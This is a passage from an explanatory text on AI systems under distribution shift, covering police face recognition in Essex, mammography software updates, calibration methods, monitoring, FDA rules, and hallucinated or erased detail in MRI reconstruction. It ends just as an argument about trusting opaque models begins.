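| Software | Corsight Apollo 4 | "The Corsight algorithm" |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| List | 180,000 photographs | About 2,000 in an average Essex deployment |
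| Listed people found | 89.3% | 50.7% |

A gap of 39 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The standard error was 0.9 points in the laboratory, and it is under 4 points in the field even if the 188 actors count as only 188 independent trials.

The threshold was the same, and it matters little in the data from the National Physical Laboratory, which found 93.8% of listed people at a threshold of 45 and 83.1% at 63. The difference in list length should have had the opposite effect, if any, since finding someone among 180,000 photographs should be no easier than among 2,000. The mix of people cannot explain much either, because the laboratory's results for combinations of ethnicity and sex ranged only from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men.

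The remaining possible explanations for the gap are differences in the software version, the conditions and the counting. Jennings does not say which version was used in Chelmsford, so it may not have been Apollo 4. But Jennings says the laboratory did its testing in May 2025, only three months after the field test, and an update made in that time would have had to be extraordinary to explain most of the gap.

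The conditions in the laboratory's footage were favourable. All five days were bright and sunny. The organisers asked participants not to bunch together or look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The photographs on the list were taken the same day, with even lighting and no glasses, so nobody had aged or changed their hair. Even so, sensitivity ranged from 84.2% to 93.3% across the days, a statistically significant difference that reflects both the surroundings and the people who attended.

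According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the actors in Chelmsford walked past cameras that police operated from marked vans. The February light, the position of the cameras, hats and scarves, and the quality of the watchlist photographs could all have lowered the score. The two tests may also have counted different people. The laboratory's figure is for people who face the camera as they pass, and a field test that also counted people who looked away would get a lower figure.

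Most of the gap is therefore probably due to shift, but the published figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Running Apollo 4 on the Chelmsford video, and the software used in Chelmsford on the 2022 video, would separate the effect of the software version from that of the conditions. The first test may no longer be possible, because Essex Police normally deletes footage within 31 days. It depends on whether the researchers kept theirs.

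The tests also produced different results on fairness. In Chelmsford, the system found about ten more of every 100 Black people than of every 100 white people. In the laboratory's test, the difference was three points, which the laboratory judged not statistically significant. Both results can be right, because groups can't differ much when a system finds nearly everyone, and harder conditions can widen a gap that is difficult to see in easier ones.

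### Which test should set the threshold

The Cambridge researchers recommended lowering the threshold. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, used the laboratory's figures to advise the force that it could lower the threshold to 51, but that the gain might not be worthwhile. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the trade-off as 1.7% more identifications for a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

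Both figures in that trade-off come from conditions that differ from those in Essex. The rise of 0.23 percentage points in false alerts applies only to the laboratory's run against 180,000 photographs. Under the laboratory's scaling, the rise for a list of 2,000 would be about 0.0026 points, or one extra false alert in 39,000 faces. The gain of 1.7 points comes from footage in which the system was already finding nine people in ten. A system that misses half of them might gain much more from a lower threshold, or hardly anything if the missed faces were turned away from the camera. The Cambridge results at several thresholds are a better guide to choosing a threshold here than the laboratory's results.

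Essex Police also has some evidence from a real deployment in Southend on 19 October 2024, where the system raised five alerts from 39,401 faces, one of them wrong. The force later replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 and got alerts for four more people, who appeared to be on the list when staff compared the pictures. Jennings infers that the live system had missed four listed people.

If so, it had found four out of eight, about the same proportion as with the actors. But at the laboratory's rates, a threshold of 40 and that day's list of 1,322 people would produce about eight false alerts in 39,401 faces. Four lookalikes would therefore not be surprising, and they would also appear to match when staff compared the pictures. Without knowing who those four people were, the replay provides little evidence about sensitivity.

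The photographs on the list can also vary, as the force's false alerts show. The wrong alert in Southend came from a thumbnail that someone had loaded instead of the original picture. Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. One came from a tiny file that the system should have rejected. Another came from a photograph of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third came from a large side-on picture of a missing child and scored 75.46.

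In the laboratory, no false alert scored above 61. A threshold of 63 would not have stopped the match with the missing child's picture, although a force relying on the laboratory result might have expected it to prevent all false alerts. The laboratory tests used only photographs of people facing the camera, so the result did not cover side views.

Essex Police paused deployments on 26 August. It then raised the minimum size of a live face the system will try to recognise from 50 pixels to 60, and set the system to reject listed photographs with faces under 100 pixels wide. Corsight also changed the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups. These changes may all be improvements, but the 89.3% and 50.7% figures don't describe the system that was redeployed in April 2026.

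### A software update as a shift

An update changes the model while the patients stay the same. For a radiologist who has learned what a score means, this has the same effect as a shift, because the link between the score and the disease has changed.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. These included 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 200 interval cancers diagnosed in the following two years.

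| Share given the top grade, 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had recalled | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version gave the top grade to 47 more of the cancers that radiologists had found, and also to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake. One would expect both changes if the update made the software agree more closely with radiologists. Closer agreement is valuable in a programme where the software replaces one of two readers, but less so where the software is meant to find what readers miss.

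The two versions gave the top grade to nearly the same number of the 200 interval cancers, but the newer version raised 23 to that grade and removed 24 from it. The study found no gain, but with that many changes, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

Eleven cancers that radiologists had found also lost the top grade after the update. In three of these, both radiologists had thought cancer at least moderately likely. Although the update was an improvement on average, a hospital that uses the top grade to decide which examinations get a second reader would no longer have assigned one to those women's examinations.

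All the images came from one model of Siemens machine. The company says it trained the newer version on data from more manufacturers and centres, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed on other equipment. A hospital can find out by running both versions on its own stored examinations before it switches.

### When a system refuses instead of failing

When conditions change, a system may fail to give an answer rather than give a wrong one. In 2018 and 2019, Google ran a trial in Thai clinics of software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software had matched specialists on stored images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 of the clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) and found nurses taking the photographs in whatever room was free, often with the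 lights on. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

The designers had intended the system to refuse images it could not grade reliably, which was safer than guessing. But nurses then had to retake photographs or send patients to a specialist elsewhere, including some patients whose images a person could have read. An accuracy figure based only on the graded images would not have reflected these retakes and referrals.

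Although the software and the clinics have changed since then, a recent experiment with robots shows that refusals still need to be reported alongside accuracy.

### Calibration under shift

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction rely on a calibration set that resembles the data the model is used on. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested these methods when the two differ. They used two models that recognise terrain, such as grass, gravel and wood, for search-and-rescue robots. They fitted the corrections on computer-generated images of a disaster arena and applied them unchanged to photographs of a physical copy of the arena.

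The first model, YOLOv8m-seg, outlines objects and surfaces and leaves the rest of the image unlabelled. On simulated images, temperature scaling with T = 19 reduced its expected calibration error from 0.448 to 0.201. On real photographs, the same correction raised the error from 0.035 to 0.642.

On the photographs, the model labelled only 1.0% of the pixels, compared with 6.0% in the simulation. It was nearly certain about the pixels the researchers could score, and it was right 98.5% of the time. Dividing its logits by 19 lowered its average confidence on those pixels to about 34%, far below its accuracy. A robot operator would have seen correct labels with confidence so low that ignoring them would have seemed sensible.

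The uncorrected error covered only the 1% of the scene that the model labeled, so its low value did not show that the model was working well. The shift did its damage by leaving the rest unlabeled, a failure similar to the rejected retinal photographs in Thailand.

The result was the opposite for the second model, a brain-inspired network that must classify every patch it receives. It was badly overconfident on both simulated and real images, and a temperature fitted in simulation reduced its error on real photographs from 0.403 to 0.067. Temperature scaling can therefore still work after conditions change if the model is wrong in the same way before and after. The study used one arena and 72 real test images, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Checking a particular system requires labelled cases from the place where people will use it.

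Standard conformal prediction had a different problem with the second model, listing all five possible classes for every image, simulated or real. A variant called adaptive conformal inference gave shorter lists and stayed within a percentage point of its targets on the real images. It lengthens its lists after a miss and shortens them after a success, so it needs the right answer soon after each prediction. The answer can be available that quickly for a robot in a test arena, but not in a breast-screening programme.

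### Correcting confidence with anomaly signals

Another approach adjusts the confidence of each output according to how unusual the input looks. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small self-driving car whose software predicts from the camera image whether the car will stay on the track.

The method first trains a network called an autoencoder to compress normal camera images and rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image measures how strange the scene is. A second network turns that measure into a temperature, which hardly changes the confidence when the scene looks normal but moves it closer to 50% the stranger the scene looks. The method also averages the predictions for the original image and eight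 slightly altered copies, because unreliable predictions tend to differ between copies.

The researchers trained the correction on artificially altered images, then tested it on darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing, four real faults that were not in the training data. The average calibration error was 0.116 with the correction, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method.

A second measure, built from the car's controls to catch steering faults that the image-based measure was expected to miss, added little to calibration. A car that steers badly soon drifts to a position from which the track looks odd, so the image-based measure detects the fault anyway. Few medical or police systems have this feedback. A wrong reading of one patient's scan, for example, does not make the next patient's scan look strange.

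An error of 0.116 is still large. The method also assumes that images with the same strangeness score are about equally unreliable, whatever made them strange. A new scanner could change every image in a way that the autoencoder rebuilds badly but the diagnostic model handles well, and confidence would then fall even though the diagnoses were still accurate. The method also cannot respond to a concept shift, such as the new drug for stroke patients, because the scans look normal.

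### What monitoring can detect, and when

A hospital or police force can track some things from the first day without knowing which of the system's answers are right. These include the software version, the scanner make, the size and sharpness of faces, the share of images the system rejects, the distribution of scores and the share of cases it flags. By counting flags, the London researchers found within about two weeks that Google's breast-screening thresholds were too low.

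A change in the share of people a system flags can have more than one cause. A system with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 5.75% of people when 1% of them have the disease. If that share rises to 9.5%, the disease may have become six times as common, or a new scanner may have raised the false positive rate to 8.8%.

Following up the flagged patients would show which case applies, because about half of them would have the disease in the first case, compared with about one in 12 in the second. Biopsies can show within weeks which patients have the disease. In live face recognition, an officer can usually check someone's identity within minutes.

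An increase in missed cancers takes much longer to detect than a change in the flag rate. Detecting a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 7% takes about 1,000 mammograms (for an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% significance level). Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 85 women with cancer. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, that requires more than 10,000 mammograms, followed by a wait of two or three years for the interval cancers to appear, by which time the supplier may have released another version.

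Waiting does not reveal how many wanted people live face recognition misses, because nobody finds out when one walks past without an alert. Essex Police's website lists 16 deployments, which together produced 145 alerts from about 281,000 faces, with every alert counted as correct. Those records would look the same whether the system found 89.3% of the people on the watchlist who walked past and missed about 17, or found 50.7% and missed about 141.

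The force now reviews alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. This could reveal a rise in false alerts for one group, but it cannot reveal misses. The force could find those by sending volunteers whose photographs are on the list past the cameras. Two dozen volunteers would be enough to tell 89% from 51%, and the force could repeat the test after each update or change of camera.

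Monitoring also depends on careful records. On its website, Essex Police reports four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces scanned", but Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces for the same number of deployments and false alerts. The false alert rate is one in 27,000 faces using the first total and one in 647,000 using the second. Causes also need to be recorded accurately, because a force that records the wrong cause may fix the wrong problem. Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images, but Jennings describes one image as of reasonable quality and another as well above the recommended size.

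### What the US regulator asks of makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. A maker normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its developers retrain every year, so in 2022 Congress allowed makers to seek approval for planned changes in advance.

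In its December 2024 guidance on these predetermined change control plans, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, set out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker needs no new application to release an update that follows it. The maker cannot use the plan to release an update that fails the plan's tests or goes beyond the changes described.

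The protection depends on which tests the plan contains. If a plan for breast-screening software required only that a new version give its top grade to at least as many cancers found at screening as the old one did, the Norwegian update would pass easily. Nobody would learn that it had brought no measurable improvement on interval cancers unless the plan also required a test on those.

After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, generally within 30 days, along with malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This works better for a broken pump than for cancer-detection software whose sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, because a single missed cancer doesn't show that misses have become more common.

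The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of some AI devices submit a plan for monitoring performance in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to detect and measure changes in performance in practice. The draft guidance is not binding, and makers often cannot see why performance has changed. But the hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner or started inviting younger women for screening, and it holds the biopsy results.

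None of this covers police face recognition in Britain. Jennings notes that live systems have no nationally agreed standard and that, until very recently, no nationally approved or mandatory test was available. Each force has had to ask its supplier for any independent test results and judge whether they applied to its own streets.

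## Detail that image reconstruction adds

Many images are partly inferred, although the tests described so far treat them as faithful records of what was in front of the sensor. The scanner or camera records less than the finished picture shows, and a model adds the rest using what it learned from other images. A mistake at this stage reaches both the radiologist and any diagnostic software, because both work from the finished picture.

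An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that add up to a picture. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) explains that long scans limit how many patients a hospital can examine and give each patient more time to move, which spoils the image. An accelerated scan therefore collects fewer measurements, only a third as many at an acceleration factor of 3. In a low-dose CT scan, the weaker X-ray beam makes the measurements noisier, and in a blurred video frame, light from neighbouring points has mixed.

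### Two pixels that sum to 10

Suppose a sensor records only the total brightness of two pixels, which is 10. The pictures (5, 5), (7, 3), (10, 0) and (0, 10) fit this measurement equally well, so which one a model returns depends on its training data. A model trained on evenly lit skin will tend to return (5, 5), while one trained on stars against a black sky will tend to return (10, 0) or (0, 10).

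The training goal also affects what the model returns. Suppose the true brightness of two pixels is (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half. Returning (5, 5) gives a squared error of 50 every time, while always returning (10, 0) gives an error of either 0 or 200, which averages 100. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore return a grey blur that is never right. If the model is instead trained to produce realistic pictures, it will return a sharp one that is wrong half the time.

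Adding any amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Patterns like this, which leave no trace in the measurement, make up the null space. If A is the operation that turns a picture x into a measurement, the null space contains every pattern n for which

A n = 0, and therefore A(x + n) = A x.

Every image is the sum of a part that the measurement determines and a part in the null space, which the measurement cannot detect. For example, if a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, the image (10, 0) is the determined part (5, 5) plus the undetected part (5, −5). An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 values. If a scanner with a single receiver collects a third of the measurements, the model must supply about 68,000 independent numbers. It has no more evidence about the patient for those numbers than a vision-language model has when it describes an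 image it never received.

One safeguard is to calculate what the sensor would have recorded if the finished picture were true, and compare that with the real measurement. The picture (7, 6) fails because its pixels sum to 13, but every picture that sums to 10 passes, however wrong it is. Noise lets more wrong pictures pass. If the sensor can be off by up to 1, the check must accept any sum within 1 of the reading, so when the true sum is 9 and the sensor reads 10, a picture that sums to 11 passes. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, false detail in a picture that passes can change the measurement by at most twice the noise level. The check therefore catches false detail that would change the measurement by more than that, but never false detail in the null space, which would not change it at all.

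A reconstructed image can match its input and still be wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to sharpen small, blurred images of handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. The network turned one blurred 4 into a clear 9 that was consistent with the blurred input.

### Added and erased detail

Besides hallucinating detail, a reconstruction model can erase real structure from the finished picture. Both errors come from the same gap in the data. A model that returns (10, 0) when the truth is (5, 5) has added a bright spot, and the reverse error erases one. Much of what a model infers will be right, because healthy brains look much alike. Its inferences are weakest where a patient differs from the people in the training images, and disease often causes such differences.

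*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces two examples of reconstruction errors from earlier studies. In a brain scan, the reconstruction added a groove to the surface of the brain. In a knee scan, it removed the signs of a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint.

In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA use the word "hallucination" only for errors that look plausible, so whether an error counts as one depends on the viewer's expertise. Radiologists recognize the streaks that a metal implant causes in a CT image and can discount them, but a false loop of bowel looks like real anatomy. They conclude that a new system could make fewer harmful errors than an old one and still lead to worse outcomes, because its errors are harder to notice.

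Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct accelerated MRI scans, contained false brain structures. In 2021, Bhadra and colleagues proposed hallucination maps, which separate errors in the measured part of an image from errors in the null space, the part that the measurements can't detect. For example, suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. If their true values are (10, 0) and the reconstructed image shows (3, 8), the error is (−7, 8). Of this, (0.5, 0.5) conflicts with the measured sum, and (−7.5, 7.5) lies in the null space because it leaves the sum unchanged.

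These maps are hard to use in a hospital because calculating the null-space error requires the true image. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, add that developers often lack the exact mathematical description of the scanner that the maps require, and that there is no universal rule for how large an error must be to count.

### Limits on every method

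Iagaru and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same measurement. Both images produce the same data, so a method gives the same answer for both. In the two-pixel example, the most different images are (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are about 14.1 apart (the square root of 200). The answer (5, 5) is about 7.1 from each, and any other answer is further from at least one of them.

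They also prove that a method must hallucinate for some possible patients if it always returns a single realistic picture that agrees with the data. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are the only realistic pictures, the method must return one of them, and it will be wrong whenever the other is true. It could avoid this by returning an unrealistic blur or by showing both pictures. The proof covers hand-written rules as well as neural networks, so a better network cannot remove the limit, though recording more data can. The proof does not show how often such patients occur.

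To test whether real anatomy can disappear in this way, the researchers simulated an eightfold acceleration of brain scans from the fastMRI collection. They cut a detail out of one scan, removed the part of it that the accelerated scan would have recorded, and blended the rest into another scan. The altered scan produced almost the same measurements as the original. Using this method, they added blood vessels to one scan, removed some from another, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third and added a cyst to a fourth.

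All four altered scans looked realistic. The reconstruction network, a widely used design called a U-Net, returned nearly the same picture with or without the change. If a patient really had that cyst, the network would have erased it, and checking the picture against the measurement would not have revealed the error.

A substantial part of a fifth detail, labelled as a mass, was recorded in the measurement. Removing that part changed the detail so much that it no longer looked like the original mass. A reconstruction that agrees with the data therefore could not add the mass in its original form, but it was unclear whether the altered version could still pass as real.

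Some lesions are more at risk than others, and the risk also depends on how much data the scan skips. The simulation was harsher than many clinical scans because it combined eightfold acceleration with a single receiver coil. Clinical scanners have several coils, each most sensitive to a different part of the body, and comparing their signals recovers some of the missing information. The five examples show that ordinary anatomy and a cyst can vanish, but not how often this happens to patients.

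### Methods for finding false detail

Kc and colleagues, also at the FDA, developed sFRC, a method that compares a reconstructed image with a reference image made from a full scan of the same patient. It divides both images into small squares and measures how well each pair of squares agrees at every level of detail. Agreement normally drops at the finest level, where noise dominates. The method flags a square if agreement drops at a coarser level than a cutoff, which experts set using known errors in a few images.

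They tested it on MRI scans of four children's brains, using a U-Net that other researchers had trained on scans of adults. They also tested total variation, a hand-written rule that favours smooth areas with sharp edges.

| Share of data used | Reconstruction | Squares flagged (of 196) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Standard formula | 2 |
| Half | Standard formula | 22 |
| A third | Standard formula | 60 |
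| A third | U-Net | 43 |
| A third | Total variation | 42 |

The U-Net restored some of the image quality lost by skipping two-thirds of the data, but its images were far less faithful than the full scan. The hand-written rule did about as well, so this kind of error is not unique to neural networks. When the researchers reviewed the flagged squares with a medical officer, nearly all contained an anomaly, such as a lost groove or thickened grey matter.

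Kc and colleagues call the share of flagged squares a hallucination rate, but the method also flags blur. In their CT tests, ordinary enlargement, which only blends neighbouring pixels, had a rate of 37–39%, compared with 4–8% for neural networks. A person still has to check each flagged square for false anatomy. The researchers also set the CT cutoff using five images from the patient whose 188 images they then tested, so the cutoff may work less well on other people.

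The method missed some errors, including damage to a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain. It also needs a full scan for comparison, and a hospital that has one doesn't need the accelerated version. It is therefore useful for testing a product before purchase, but it cannot check a new patient's accelerated scan.

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, base their method on conformal prediction and tested it on astronomical images, among others. They break each image into small patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. For each pattern, they use images with known truth to set a margin that contains the true strength in, say, 90% of cases. The score is the average amount by which the truth falls outside this margin, with a cap on very large values:

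score = average of max(|reconstructed strength − true strength| − margin, 0)

A pattern adds to the total only if its strength in the picture exceeds its true strength by more than the margin, and it adds only the excess over that margin. With a margin of 3, a pattern shown at strength 8 adds 3 if its true strength is 2 and nothing if its true strength is 6. Li and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could have different scores, so the method can help a buyer choose between such models.

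The score can miss a network's usual errors because the margin depends on them. If a network often adds faint stars that do not exist, the margin widens to include them and the score does not count them. Calculating the score also requires the true image. The margins can be calculated for a new image without it, and they show where the network tends to be unreliable, but a wide margin does not prove that a particular spot is false.

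The pasting procedure doesn't require a true image. A radiologist could use it to remove the part of a cyst that the scanner would have recorded and add the rest to a doubtful area of the finished picture. If the result still looks like a cyst, the scan can't rule one out there. If only an unrealistic smear remains, a cyst of that kind would have left a visible trace. But the radiologist has to know what to look for, and the software needs an exact description of the scanner. The test also shows only what is possible, and a cyst that the scan can't rule out may still be very unlikely.

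### Why quality scores miss a false lesion

Developers usually judge reconstructions by scores that average over the whole image. One of the most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(maximum brightness² ÷ mean squared error)

An image with a false lesion can have a better peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) than one with faint grain. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, suppose the only error is a false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is 0.3 too bright. The mean squared error is 100 × 0.3² ÷ 102,400, or about 0.00009, which gives a PSNR of 40.6 dB. If the image instead has no false lesion but every pixel is off by 0.01, a grain that most people would not notice, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the PSNR is 40.0 dB.

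Real networks can also score better without making fewer local errors. Kc and colleagues compared two networks that sharpen CT images. On one set of test images, the more advanced network had a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (36.1 compared with 33.7) and did better on structural similarity, another common score. But sFRC flagged 901 of 12,032 squares in its images, compared with 787 in the older network's. The researchers say that some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

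Buğday and colleagues tested three standard scores by causing errors on purpose. They searched for tiny changes to the raw MRI data that would make a network add a short white line to the reconstructed image. For one network, brain images reconstructed with and without these changes had an average structural similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. The three scores could not reliably separate reconstructions with false detail from those without. Because the researchers designed the changes to cause errors, the experiment does not show how often ordinary noise causes them.

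### What faster scans and lower doses offer

Accelerated imaging also prevents errors, since patients have less time to move during a shorter scan. In CT, learned reconstruction may allow a lower radiation dose, and the usual principle is to use the lowest dose that still gives an image good enough for the diagnosis. A fair assessment therefore compares the reconstructed image with the slower or higher-dose scan the patient would otherwise have had, including that scan's faults.

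*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, a study of 26 patients, found no clear case of the faster scan hiding disease. By the rule of three, the faster scan could still hide disease in up to about one patient in nine, or more if some of the 26 had no disease. Some doctors at the hospital prefer to combine fast and conventional scans in one examination.

Ratings of image quality can mislead. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, two neuroradiologists rated standard images and images reconstructed from half of the same data, without knowing which was which. One, who rated images from 80 people, gave the images made from half the data significantly higher ratings on several measures. Half the data cannot contain more information about a patient than all of it, so those ratings must partly reflect how clean the images looked.

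Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product. Image quality was as good as or better than that of the standard scan in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them contained new artifacts. The second figure includes artifacts of every kind, many of which may have been harmless or easy to recognise.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy are more informative because they ask whether readers reach the right answer. *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes* (2026) had four readers look for early signs of stroke on CT images, using a learned reconstruction and an older method. The published percentages imply these totals for the four readers together:

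| | Learned reconstruction | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes found, of 160 readings | 124 (77.5%) | 113 (70.6%) |
| False alarms, of 40 readings | 4 (10.0%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 76% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. All three extra false alarms came from one reader, so they are weak evidence that the learned method creates false signs of stroke. The results are encouraging, but they come from a comparison of two reconstruction methods and do not show how far a hospital could lower the dose.

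Reconstruction can sharpen an image without producing more false alarms. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. They marked 244 false lesions with the sharper reconstruction and 332 with the ordinary one, and found a similar share of the real tumours with each. Both reconstructions were learned from data, so this result favours the newer product but does not show that a fast scan can replace a full one.

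Answering that question requires readers to diagnose from both full and accelerated scans, in a study large enough to reveal a difference. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* compares full scans with three- and sixfold acceleration. Its sample of 120 scans was chosen to give at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference. A study of that size would still include few examples of any rare condition, for which a learned reconstruction also has the fewest training examples.

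### When to tell the reader

In accelerated MRI, having software mark the inferred parts of an image would not help the reader. The missing measurements are spatial frequencies, each of which contributes to the whole picture, so nearly every region is partly measured and partly inferred and would have to be marked.

Every image can at least include the acceleration factor and the name and version of the reconstruction software. A warning about a particular region is justified when a different realistic image fits the same data and would change the decision. For example, a vessel that might be missing from the image matters to a surgeon planning a route through the brain, but probably not to a doctor looking for a large bleed.

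Detail that reconstruction erases cannot be marked on the image, so the warning about it belongs in the written report. If a fast scan cannot reveal a certain kind of small cyst, a report that says "no cyst seen" should also state that limitation. Otherwise, the next doctor may take the report as evidence that there is no cyst.

A reader warned that an image may contain false detail can check it against a different measurement. Running the same data through a second network won't settle the matter, because the data still lack the same information (the null space), and two networks trained on similar images may add the same false detail. In the Deep Resolve Boost evaluation, two patients' accelerated images showed new bright areas in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there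 were no lesions. Likewise, if someone offers an enhanced video frame in court, another frame or a second camera may have recorded what the original frame missed.

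## Trusting outputs that no person can check

A radiologist who suspects false detail in a reconstructed scan can compare it with another image of the same patient. But some models report things that no doctor can see even in a perfect image or recording, and nobody can fully retrace how they reach their results. Philosophers call such a process opaque, and they disagree about what would justify a doctor in relying on it.

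### Findings that doctors cannot see

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find rhythm problems and signs of a heart attack, but they cannot reliably tell from it how well the heart pumps. For that they use an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. It measures the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. In 2019, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a neural network to detect a low ejection fraction from an ECG, using ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients. They tested it on 52,870 others. The network flagged 86% of the patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and 14% of the rest.

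In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported on a network trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye specialists knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, and were right 91% to 99% of the time in the same kind of paired comparison. Body mass could not explain this, because it ranked pairs correctly only 55% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers also filtered out fine detail, then coarse detail, and still could not find what the networks were using.

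The result on race still matters to anyone buying a diagnostic model, because such a model could use race as a shortcut and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would have no way of noticing. Measuring error rates separately for each racial group could reveal the harm but not its cause.

### From accuracy to trials

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which tested whether ECG software helps patients get a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to see the software's results or to work as usual. According to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, 22,641 adults had an ECG during the eight-month trial, and the software flagged 6% of them.

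Within 90 days, doctors who saw the results had diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other doctors. That is about a third more, or five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among flagged patients whose doctors saw the result, about half had an echocardiogram, and 19.5% received the diagnosis. Roughly 39% of those scanned therefore had a low ejection fraction, but the rate among the unscanned half is unknown.

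A later randomised trial at a single academic centre involved hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. According to Balakumar and Chan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction*, the software improved early detection without increasing the number of echocardiograms, which would mean it helped doctors choose better whom to scan. A ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Diagnosis and Prognostication in Low Ejection Fraction Using Electrocardiograms*, probably describes the same trial, with 13,631 patients in Taiwan.

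The studies published in 2026 test accuracy rather than the effect on care. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and Strom, 2026) used the records of 16,000 people at four US sites who had each had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. Doctors had ordered the echocardiograms in ordinary practice, usually for a reason, so the results may not apply to people without suspected heart disease. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) reports accurate screening in Kenya, where an ECG is relatively cheap.

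### Confirmation by a scan or only by time

No doctor can check the software's finding by reading the ECG, but an echocardiogram can confirm or refute it within days. Doctors also cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but they can check the software's answer by asking the patient.

A risk of future disease can't be confirmed on the day of the test. In the 2019 Mayo Clinic study, some patients had a positive ECG result but a normal echocardiogram, which would usually count as a false alarm. They were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as patients with a negative result. Some of these apparent false alarms may therefore have been early warnings, but nobody could have known which ones at the time.

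Waiting to see what happens to one patient does not show whether that patient's risk estimate was right, because a stated probability can be tested only against the outcomes of many patients.

Treating patients makes it harder to test whether a prediction was right. *AI-guided ECG screening to target guideline heart-failure medications* describes a study in Taipei with a planned enrollment of 5,000 people whose ejection fraction is normal but whose ECG suggests a high risk. The study tests whether starting heart-failure drugs early lowers that risk. If the drugs work, a patient who would have become ill stays well, as would a patient who was flagged by mistake. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing treated people with similar people who did not receive the drugs.

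### The argument for trusting opaque models

The case for relying on such outputs has three premises:

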